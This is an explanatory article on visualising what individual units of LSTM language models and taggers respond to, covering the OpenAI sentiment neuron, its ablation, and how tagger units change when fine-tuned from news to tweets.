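# Visualising What Individual Units Respond To Before and After Transfer Learning in Language Models

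## Units, their stimuli and fine-tuning

A neural language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through one or more hidden layers, each of which outputs another list of numbers. A unit is one position in such an output. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron in the same way, as the output of a single dimension of any component of the network. A unit gives one number for every word, so a researcher can run a large body of text through the model and note which words produce the highest and lowest numbers. Sometimes those words have something obvious in common, such as all being determiners or kinds of food, and the list of words then describes the unit.

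These lists can also show part of what changes in a model during transfer learning. Engineers often train a model on a kind of text that is plentiful, such as news, and then continue the training on a kind that is scarce, such as hand-labelled tweets. The second round changes the model's weights, which are too many and too entangled to read directly. Comparing word lists made before and after it shows whether a unit still responds to its old words, responds to new ones, or responds to no recognisable group. Much of this work used recurrent networks. Some were language models in the strict sense, which predict the next word or character, and others were taggers, which assign a label such as "noun" to each word.

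### How an LSTM processes a sentence

A recurrent network takes the words of a sentence one at a time and carries a vector of numbers over from each word to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two: a cell state $c_t$, which stores information, and a hidden state $h_t$, which the rest of the network receives. At position $t$ the network combines the vector for the current word, $x_t$, with the previous hidden state and computes four new vectors:

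$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The two states then follow, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication position by position:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
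$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a cell can gather information over many words without affecting other layers while its output gate stays near 0, and then suddenly affect them when the gate opens.

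Each hidden unit is the output gate, which is between 0 and 1, times the $\tanh$ of the cell state, so it lies between −1 and 1. The cell state itself has no such limit, as *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) notes in an analysis of LSTMs that count symbols. When the forget gate is near 1, each word can add or subtract almost 1, and the total can keep growing. If a cell has reached 2, its $\tanh$ is about 0.96, and an output gate of 0.9 makes the hidden unit 0.87. An output gate of 0.05 makes it only 0.05, and a heatmap of the hidden unit would show almost nothing.

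A cell at −2 with an open gate gives −0.87, which is as strong a response as +0.87. The neutral value of an LSTM unit is 0, in the middle of its range, whereas in many other networks 0 is a unit's lowest value and means "off". The next layer multiplies each unit by a weight, and −0.87 times a weight of −2 contributes exactly as much as 0.87 times 2. The sign a unit ends up with is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of all the weights that produce one unit's candidate value $g$, its cell state and hidden state change sign at every word. If we also reverse the sign of every weight that multiplies its hidden value, the network computes the same outputs as before. A unit may therefore go to +0.9 on plural nouns in one model, while a unit with the same role goes to −0.9 on them in another, which is why a careful list covers both ends of the range.

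Taggers usually contain two LSTMs, one running from left to right and one from right to left, and join their hidden states at each word. Half the units at a word therefore depend on the words before it and half on the words after it.

### Stimulus responses and the two ways to picture them

A unit's stimulus response is how its activation varies with the words or sentences in the model's input. For a layer with $d$ units and a corpus of $n$ words, the activations form a $d \times n$ matrix $M$, where $M_{jt}$ is the activation of unit $j$ at word $t$. Row $j$ contains everything we can learn from the corpus about unit $j$'s response.

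A heatmap prints the text for a stretch of that row, with each word or character coloured by its value. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, drew such maps for a word-level LSTM language model with 64 units, using purple for strong negative and green for strong positive activation. One hidden unit responded strongly to function words such as the determiner "a". To test whether the word or its position mattered, they shuffled the words, and the response remained. Another hidden unit was active when a preposition introduced a phrase of its own, as in "in the garden", but not when it belonged to the verb before it, as in "spill over".

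The top-k list sorts the whole row and keeps the top $k$ words or short passages, and often the bottom $k$ too. It covers a corpus instead of a sentence, but it drops the context unless the researcher prints that too. A list of single words would not have separated the two uses of prepositions that Qian and colleagues could see in their heatmap. The top-k list also shows only extremes, so twenty similar words at the top reveal little about the thousands in the middle, where most of the unit's activations fall. Sajjad and colleagues add that interpreting such visualisations is subjective and laborious, that many units have no visible theme, and that some respond to several unrelated things. Examining units one at a time can also miss a concept that a group of units represents jointly.

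A strong response from a unit does not establish that the model's output depends on that unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) plotted the values of units in networks that classify the sentiment of sentences. It separately measured how the output depends on the input, using a saliency score, which is the size of the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each coordinate of a word's input vector. Saliency can also fail to show what the output depends on. In a simple recurrent network, the first clause of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" had almost no saliency, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, which it could hardly have done without using that clause.

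### From receptive fields to recurrent networks

The practice of describing a cell by what excites it comes from physiology. Charles Sherrington introduced the term "receptive field" in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin where a stimulus could set off a scratch reflex, and in 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline applied it to single cells in the frog retina. The best-known example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how the cells stayed silent when shown spots of light and dark. In 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, Hubel and Wiesel inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus and the cell fired rapidly. It was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot. Someone reading a top-k list could similarly misidentify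 what a unit responds to, since the words on the list may share a property other than the first one that comes to mind.

Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, whose taggers are one of the main cases of units compared across transfer, trace their own method back to Hubel and Wiesel's receptive fields. The route ran through computer vision. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with the obvious procedure, which is to find the images in a dataset that activate a unit most. They saw three difficulties with it: how many images to keep, how to work out what they share, and how to tell which part of each image was responsible. Their alternative was to construct the best input instead of searching for it. With the network's weights $\theta$ fixed,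 they looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} \, h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

the input $x$ of a given overall size $\rho$ that maximises the activation $h_{ij}$ of unit $i$ in layer $j$. They started from random noise and repeatedly moved $x$ in the direction that raised the activation. On handwritten digits and on image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels they no longer did, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the first datasets were simple. They also proposed, as future work, to compare a network's features after supervised training in order to learn what the earlier unsupervised training had contributed. That is already the question about transfer.

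Their construction does not carry over directly to language because words, unlike pixel brightness, can't be adjusted by small amounts. Most work on text therefore went back to searching a corpus.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, produced the most familiar pictures of this approach. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million), then coloured the text by the value of single cells. One cell started each line at a high value and declined with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or code comments, and one rose with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell held its value over a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. These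 few chosen examples are enough to show that such cells exist in networks trained on real data, which was the aim, but they do not show how common the cells are. The LSTM also predicted line breaks and closing brackets better than a model that saw only the preceding 20 characters. This result is consistent with the behaviour of these cells, but it was measured on the whole network and does not tie any one cell to those predictions.

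The colours in these heatmaps show $\tanh(c_t)$, the stored value before the output gate acts, not the hidden unit $h_t$. The difference can matter, as Qian and colleagues found cells that tracked the model's position in the sentence but no hidden units that correlated strongly with it. *LSTMVis* (2016), a tool for exploring recurrent networks, can display either, and its developers found the cell states easier to work with.

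Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) developed top-k lists for recurrent networks in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. Their network used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs and have no separate cell state. Its two pathways shared word vectors and were trained on the same photograph captions. One pathway was a language model, and the other predicted features of the photograph from its caption. Kádár and colleagues ran held-out captions through both, stored the activation matrix, sorted each row and read the highest-ranked three-word and five-word contexts. They explicitly assumed that high activation indicates importance. One unit of the image pathway had "two teddy bears" and "teddy bears posing" near the top. One unit of the language model had "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing", which both contain a vehicle followed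 by a verb of motion.

Some of their units show why a single word is often too small a stimulus. The activation of one food unit in the image pathway rose modestly at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The unit responded most to a second food after a first, but a list of isolated words would have made it look like a unit for potatoes.

These pictures serve a different purpose from probing classifiers, the more common way to study what a hidden layer contains. To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, collects its hidden vectors for words with known labels, such as parts of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy suggests that the layer encodes the property, though a strong probe may also have learned the task on its own. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues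 (2018) ranked individual LSTM units by the weights that a linear probe assigned to them, so Meftah and colleagues' objection that probes describe whole layers and not units is too broad. They are right that probes can find only properties for which somebody has labelled data. This limitation matters more when a model moves to an unfamiliar kind of text, where a spelling such as "gonna" can appear at the top of a unit's list even if nobody thought to look for it. However, a list gives only an impression of what a unit responds to, without the reproducible score that a probe provides.

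### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen reuse

Pretraining is the first round of training, on the source data. For the second round, on the target data, an engineer reuses one or more of the pretrained layers and usually adds a new output layer with random weights on top. In frozen reuse, also called feature extraction, the weights of the reused layers stay fixed and only the new layer learns. In fine-tuning, training adjusts the reused layers too. Summarising experience with both methods, Meftah and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually gives better results, except where the labelled target data are sparse or noisy, and that frozen reuse takes less computation. A later compromise inserts small trainable layers between frozen ones.

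Whether the weights are frozen or fine-tuned determines how to interpret a change in a unit's visualisation. If the word vectors and the hidden layer are both frozen, every unit gives exactly the same value for the same sentence before and after adaptation, so any difference between two top-k lists must come from the corpora that supplied the words. Fine-tuning can change the response itself, so a fair comparison has to use the same text before and after.

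The source and target can also differ in domain, in task or, often, in both. A change of domain means doing the same task on different text, as when a part-of-speech tagger moves from news to tweets. A change of task means producing a different kind of output, as when a network trained to predict the next word learns to judge whether a review is favourable. A new domain gives a unit new words to respond to, while a new task also changes which responses are useful. Kádár and colleagues' two pathways isolate the effect of the task because they used the same captions and word vectors. The language model's units were more closely associated with grammatical patterns than the image pathway's units were, as measured by mutual information.

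### Comparing a unit with itself

Suppose that unit 169 of a tagger responds to one group of words before fine-tuning and to another group afterwards. To say that the unit has changed, one must have grounds for treating it as the same unit. The grounds lie in how fine-tuning works. Training starts from the pretrained weights, $\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{source}}$, and takes many small steps

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_s),$$

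each of which shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error $L_{\text{target}}$ on the new data. Row 169 of each weight matrix before a step becomes row 169 after it, and no step swaps rows. The unit at the end thus descends from the unit at the start by a traceable series of changes, and a researcher can stop at any point in the series and draw up the list again.

Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights little in total. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image classifiers and found that those started from the same pretrained weights ended close together, with similar features and mistakes, whereas those started from random weights ended further apart and differed more in both. According to *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), weights stay near their pretrained values even when the target images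 look quite unlike the source images. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) reports that weights move less when the source and target datasets are similar. The shared starting point makes it meaningful to compare a unit before and after fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that the unit keeps its role. A small total change can include a large change in one row of weights, and a unit's response also depends on the word vectors and layers beneath it, which may have changed as well.

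Two models trained separately from different random weights offer no such footing, because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the short proof for a network with one hidden layer. The output is a sum over units,

$$\sum_j a_j \, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias into unit $j$, $a_j$ are the weights out of it and $\sigma$ is now any activation function. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the units can trade places, each taking its weights along, and the function stays the same.

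In a recurrent network the hidden state feeds back into itself, which makes the bookkeeping stricter. The rows and columns of the recurrent weights must undergo the same permutation, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) explains. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists everything that has to move together in an LSTM. With $P$ for the matrix that reorders the units, and with $W$, $U$ and $b$ as in the equations above, the rule for all four sets of weights is

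$$W \to PW, \qquad U \to P U P^\top, \qquad b \to Pb,$$

and the columns of the next layer's input weights follow the same order. Every gate, cell and hidden value then appears in its new position at every word, and the output does not change. A layer of 64 units, the size that Qian and colleagues used, has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings. Random initial weights and the course of training determine which one a model ends up with, so unit 169 of one model has no more to do with unit 169 of another than with any other unit.

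To compare units across separately trained models, researchers must first find which units correspond, if any do. An earlier comparison of image networks, which Kádár and colleagues cite, aligned similar units and found that some features recurred across networks while others seemed to depend on the random initialisation. Dalvi and colleagues trained several LSTM models from different initial weights on different portions of the data, then scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit of another model over the same words. They hypothesised that independently trained networks converge on the important properties, so they took a high score as a sign that the unit matters to the task. The score uses the signed correlation, not its absolute value, so a unit whose counterpart has the opposite sign can score low even though the two carry the same information.

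## The sentiment unit of a language model trained on reviews

The cells that Karpathy and colleagues coloured mostly tracked the layout of a text, such as the length of a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracked something more abstract: whether a reviewer was pleased or displeased. They wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text would learn features useful for judging sentiment, and had not set out to study single units. They suspected that earlier attempts had done poorly partly because of the training text, since training on novels does little to teach a model how customers complain.

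### The model and its training

Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model read one byte (one character in ordinary English) at a time and predicted the next. It had a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly 80 million weights. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. By the end of training, its prediction error was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of 46% every time.

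The layer was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced. It first combines the current input with the previous hidden state by multiplication,

$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) \odot (W_{mh} h_{t-1}),$$

and then uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ in the formulas for the three gates and the candidate. The cell state and hidden state follow as in an ordinary LSTM. In the ordinary version, the current character adds the same amount to each gate's input whatever came before. Here it also rescales the contribution of the past, so each character in effect has its own recurrent weights. Krause and colleagues argued that this helps a model recover from surprises. In their tests, a multiplicative LSTM and a two-layer ordinary one did about equally badly on the most surprising characters, but on the character after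 a surprise the multiplicative one needed 2.26 bits against 2.48.

### How one unit stood out

To reuse the model, Radford and colleagues froze it, ran each labelled text through it from start to finish, and kept the final cell state. They applied $\tanh$ to each of the 4,096 values, which gave a vector $z$ with entries between −1 and 1. On top of these vectors they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each unit one weight. With labels $y_n$ of +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, it minimises

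$$\sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w^\top z_n + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The last term, an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero.

This classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's own account of the work, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble.

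The classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and one unit's weight was much larger than the rest. Rakesh Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, repeated the analysis with the released model and identified this unit as unit 2388. The L1 penalty probably exaggerates this concentration, because when several units carry overlapping information, it tends to keep the most predictive one and drop the others. A small weight therefore does not mean that a unit is unrelated to sentiment.

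Radford and colleagues then discarded the other 4,095 units and fitted a threshold to this one. It classified 92.30% of full-length IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when using all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

The sentiment unit has appeared in more than one training run. In a later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in how they parameterised the weights, and its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. Other groups also found a sentiment unit in their reproductions, sometimes with the opposite sign, which is expected because the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. The amount of training data seems to matter. Denk (2018), who trained smaller versions for a bachelor's thesis, found that no sentiment unit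 emerged from 0.2 million reviews.

It is less clear why a model would store sentiment in a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggested, without testing either idea, that sentiment helps predict what a reviewer will write next, and that the gates of an LSTM, which act on each unit separately, may make the network more likely to align its features with single units.

### The histogram, the heatmap and the fixed unit

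Two pictures made the unit famous. One is a histogram of its final values over the IMDB reviews, with one hump of mostly negative reviews and another of mostly positive ones. The other is a heatmap of six reviews that colours each character from red to green by the unit's value at that point. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift the colour sharply, and there are also large shifts at the ends of sentences. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer complains that something "got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

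The histogram is the better evidence because it covers a whole dataset. Radford and colleagues drew the heatmap's six reviews at random from 100 they had selected for high contrast, so the heatmap shows how the unit can behave but not how it usually does. Chada's heatmaps of restaurant reviews include some failures. The unit treated a sarcastic opening as praise, and it turned positive when a disappointed customer recommended a different restaurant.

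Both pictures show only that the unit's value correlates with sentiment. To test whether the value affects the model's output, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's hidden state at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At 1 the model wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote "A waste of time and money." Some reviews written at −1 still contained praise, which they thought might be because the training corpus had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

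They printed random samples but did not count how often the sentiment came out as intended. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave a multiplicative LSTM 1,000 real reviews as prompts, generated 20 new reviews from each, and used a separate classifier to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. With Amazon prompts, forcing the unit to the sign that matched the original's sentiment raised the share of matches from 63.2% to 70.7%. With prompts from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, the share was 71.0% without forcing and 70.1% with it, a difference smaller than the standard error. The unit influences what the model writes, but it is a much weaker control than the printed samples suggest.

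### How far the unit carried over

The frozen features worked well on film reviews, which resemble product reviews. Yelp reviews differ a little more from product reviews, but Chada classified about 93.7% of them correctly using only unit 2388 and a threshold at zero. Chada described this as needing no supervision. Setting the threshold required no labels, but finding the unit among the 4,096 units required labelled reviews.

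Radford and colleagues found that the accuracy of the full representation on Yelp levelled off after about ten labelled examples. It rose by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%, as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. A linear classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 95.64% on the same data.

They offered several explanations for this ceiling. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews, so the model may never have learned to represent them. A model that reads byte by byte may retain mainly the last few sentences of a long text. A linear classifier on top of fixed features also has limited capacity, however many labels it is trained on. Chada's results are some evidence against the second explanation, because the Yelp reviews that the unit misclassified were not generally longer than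 the others.

The size of the layer was also part of the problem. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) reports that a frozen model with 8,192 units reached 93.8% on SST. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* reports that a wider LSTM cut the error on IMDB from 7.12% in the original work to 5.01%. The wider LSTM had most of its connections removed to keep the number of weights about the same.

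The features did worse on text less like reviews. One standard test is to rate how closely two sentences are related in meaning, using descriptions of images and videos such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The model's scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.868 for a network built for this task.

### Removing the unit

If almost all the information about sentiment sits in one unit, a classifier without that unit should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this with the released weights. They trained a new classifier on all 4,096 units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on the 4,095 others, using four sets of reviews:

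| Accuracy (%) | SST | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Removing the unit made almost no difference to accuracy, which fell by less than 0.7 points on three of the sets and rose by 0.11 points on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest took the rise as a sign that the unit can hinder a classifier, but it amounts to about two sentences of the SST test set, too few to support that conclusion.

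Radford and colleagues based their conclusion on IMDB, which the table shows was the most favourable case. The unit alone came within 0.9 points of the full set on IMDB but fell at least 3 points short on the other three datasets. On SST, the gap means about 39% more errors.

To see how widely information about sentiment was spread, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units drawn at random. Most of them beat the sentiment unit on SST, although only about one in forty such draws would include that unit. This shows that much of the information about sentiment lies outside the sentiment unit, but not that the unit is ordinary, since 100 units can hold more information than one. When they tested units individually, some rivalled the sentiment unit and many predicted sentiment poorly.

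Summarising a text by averaging the cell states over all positions, instead of using only the last one, lowered accuracy on SST from 91.76% to 88.03% but raised it slightly on IMDB, from 92.28% to 92.82%. With averaging, the classifier also gave large weights to more units, so the single unit's prominence comes partly from using only the final cell state.

Using only the final state also makes a classifier easy to mislead. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the final-state classifier's accuracy dropped to 52.17%, close to guessing, while the averaged-state classifier's accuracy stayed at 89.13%. One added word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten added words lowered the final-state classifier's accuracy to 50.30%. These classifiers used all the units, so the weakness is not limited to unit 2388. It is consistent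 with the heatmaps, in which one strong word can change the unit's value a lot.

### Readable, sufficient and necessary

Both papers can be right about their measurements because they measured different things. A unit is readable if its value follows a property that a person can name, and the histogram and heatmap support that claim for unit 2388. The other two claims concern a task. Write $A(S)$ for the test accuracy of a classifier trained on the set of units $S$. Unit $j$ is sufficient for the task if

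$$A(\{j\}) \approx A(\text{all}),$$

and it is necessary if

$$A(\text{all} \setminus \{j\}) \ll A(\text{all}).$$

A unit can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. For example, if two units hold the same number, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the answer depends on whether two units have the same sign, both are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own.

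The sentiment unit is close to sufficient on IMDB, less so on shorter texts, and not necessary on any of the four sets. Radford and colleagues wrongly concluded from the IMDB result that the unit held nearly all the information. The other units add little to it, but they may contain much of the same information. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later study of larger models, reports that a single direction in activation space, generally a weighted sum of many units, captures most of the sentiment in a range of tasks.

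Donnelly and Roegiest's result is limited because they removed the unit only from the classifier's input, and it stayed active in the language model. At every byte its hidden value entered $m_t$, through which it could affect all the other units. Some of the other 4,095 units may therefore have predicted sentiment well because they received information about sentiment from the sentiment unit. Testing whether the language model itself depends on the unit would require switching it off while the model reads and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next byte. Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the model writes does intervene in the running model, but it shows only that the unit has influence, not that the model depends on it.

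### Reuse without adaptation

All of these experiments reused the language model with its weights frozen after training on Amazon reviews. They show that a unit can be useful on new text, but not how a unit changes when training continues.

In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) did continue the training. They took a multiplicative LSTM and a transformer, a non-recurrent network, both trained on the Amazon reviews, and fine-tuned them on labelled tweets. Fine-tuning made both significantly better at recognising emotions. Many of the tweets were about video games, and Kant and colleagues point out that words like "war" and "sick" are not necessarily negative there. If the weights are frozen, a unit that goes negative at "sick" will keep doing so in the same context, and only the classifier above it can compensate. Fine-tuning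 could change the unit's response, but a gain in accuracy does not show whether it did.

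## A news tagger fine-tuned on tweets: the words that drive each unit

In *Joint Learning of Pre-Trained and Random Units for Domain Adaptation*, Meftah, Tamaazousti and colleagues (2019) trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper articles and fine-tuned it on tweets. They listed the words that most strongly activated individual units before fine-tuning and at several points during it. In 2021, Meftah and colleagues extended the analysis to more units, datasets and tasks. They concluded that many pretrained units are biased, meaning that they keep responding to what mattered in news even where tweets follow different conventions.

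The published lists show units that keep their old responses, but the lists show less change than the accompanying descriptions suggest. The connection between these units and the tagger's mistakes is still a conjecture.

### The tagger and its training

The tagger has three parts. The first joins two vectors to represent each word. One is a 300-number word vector from GloVe, a public set of vectors based on 42 billion words of web text, and it ignores capitalisation. The other comes from a small bidirectional LSTM that reads the word letter by letter, including capitals. The second part is a bidirectional LSTM that reads the joined vectors in sentence order, and the lists describe its 200 units. The third part is an output layer that computes a score for each tag from the 200 units' values, and the tagger picks the highest-scoring tag. Since "Man" and "man" have the same GloVe vector, a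 unit can respond to them differently only because of the letter-reading LSTM or the surrounding words.

Meftah and colleagues pretrained the tagger on the hand-tagged Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which has 912,344 training words and 36 tags. They then copied the first two parts into a new tagger and gave it an output layer with random weights, because source and target datasets often use different tags. Finally, they trained all three parts on tagged tweets, separately for each of the TPoS, ArK and TweeBank collections. In 2021 they added chunking, which marks out the phrases of a sentence, and named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. They used a separate news corpus to pretrain for each of these tasks.

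The table compares three taggers on each dataset: one trained from scratch on tweets, one that kept the pretrained layers frozen, and one that fine-tuned them.

| Target dataset | Tags | Training words | From scratch (%) | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPoS | 40 | 10,500 | 86.82 | 86.08 | 89.57 |
| ArK | 25 | 26,500 | 91.10 | 85.25 | 92.09 |
| TweeBank | 17 | 24,753 | 91.66 | 87.93 | 93.23 |
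| TChunk (chunking) | 18 | 10,652 | 85.96 | 81.49 | 88.86 |

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch every time, and frozen reuse was the worst of the three. The frozen and fine-tuned taggers (the last two columns) both use a new output layer trained on the same tweets, and that layer receives only the 200 unit values. Their 5.3-point gap on TweeBank must therefore come from changes in those values. Whatever the lists show about a few units, fine-tuning improved the 200-unit layer as a whole.

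### The white dog and the waterfall

The idea of a biased unit came from computer vision. In 2019 Meftah and colleagues cited a network trained to recognise objects and then fine-tuned to recognise scenes. A unit that had responded to white dogs became highly sensitive to white waterfalls. They took this as a sign that pretrained units are biased by what they learned from the source data.

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, describe this unit briefly, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives a fuller account. The network first learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, and then from Places365, a collection sorted by scene. To name what a unit responded to, the researchers ran the network over a separate set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts,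 textures and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They scored unit $k$ against concept $c$ by

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ with the label $c$, and $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels where the unit is most active, using a cut-off that only 0.5% of all pixels exceed. The score is 1 if the two sets always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and the concept with that score became its label.

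The white-dog unit, number 15 in its layer, was briefly labelled "white" and "crystalline" before its final label, "waterfall". Of the 256 units in the layer, 139 kept the same concept through fine-tuning. For the other 117, the old and new concepts were usually visibly similar: in shape in 47 cases, texture in 31, colour in 18 and type of object in 13. Only 8 showed no clear similarity.

This is good evidence that a unit's history limits what it turns into, but weaker evidence for the claim about tweets, that units keep an old response and this harms the tagger. Unit 15 acquired a new role that suited the new task, and the fine-tuned network was almost exactly as accurate as one trained from scratch. The vision researchers also used the same labelled images before and after fine-tuning, so a new label had to reflect a change in the unit. Some comparisons in the tweet study lack that safeguard.

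### How the lists are made

Kádár and colleagues had drawn up their lists once, at the end of training. Meftah and colleagues argued that the final state alone does not show how a unit got there, so they repeated the procedure throughout fine-tuning. For a given unit $j$ it works as follows:

1. Save the tagger before fine-tuning, as epoch 0, and again after every few epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training tweets.
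2. Run each saved version over the same $N$ words of held-out tweets and record the unit's activation at every word.
3. Arrange the activations in a matrix $A^{(j)}$ with $N$ rows and one column for each saved version, so that $a^{(j)}_{y,z}$ is the unit's activation on word $y$ at epoch $z$.
4. Sort each column separately. The ten words with the highest values form the positive list for that epoch, and the ten with the lowest values form the negative list.
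5. Run the tagger from epoch 0 over held-out news as well, and place the resulting ten words in an extra column at the left.

For an LSTM unit the negative list matters as much as the positive one, and the best-known example, unit 169, comes from it.

Each column has its own order, so a row does not follow one word through time, and a reader has to find "Man" again in each column. The figures also list the words without their activations, so a unit's list could stay the same even if its response to all of its top words halved. They omit the surrounding tweets too.

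### Unit 169: names or capital letters

According to Meftah and colleagues, unit 169 is highly sensitive to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning on TweeBank, they write, it is sensitive to words with a capital first letter, whether or not these are proper nouns, such as "Man" and "Father". This sounds as though the unit's response broadened as training went on. The lists in their figure, here in alphabetical order, suggest otherwise:

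| Text and stage | The ten words with the most negative activation |
|---|---|
| News, before fine-tuning | Attorney, Fireman, George, HUD, Jersey, Turner, Union, Upham, Washington, Yeutter |
| Tweets, before fine-tuning | Aigbe, Carey, DNP, Grey, John, Lincoln, Man, Peter, Senegal, Wife |
| Tweets, epoch 30 | Aigbe, Carey, DNP, Father, Hannigan, John, Lincoln, Man, Peter, Senegal |

The first two lists come from the same tagger with the same weights, run on different text, and they have no words in common. "Man" and "Wife" are already in the second list, before the tagger had trained on any tweets. The second and third lists come from the same tweets, before and after up to 30 epochs of fine-tuning, and they share eight of their ten words. In the third list, "Father" and "Hannigan" replace "Grey" and "Wife".

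The list has two clear examples of ordinary nouns at epoch 0, four at epoch 10 ("Wife", "Father", "Man" and "Gospel"), three at epoch 20 and two at epoch 30, so the intermediate columns do not show a gradual shift towards ordinary nouns either. Six words, including "Man", appear at every stage.

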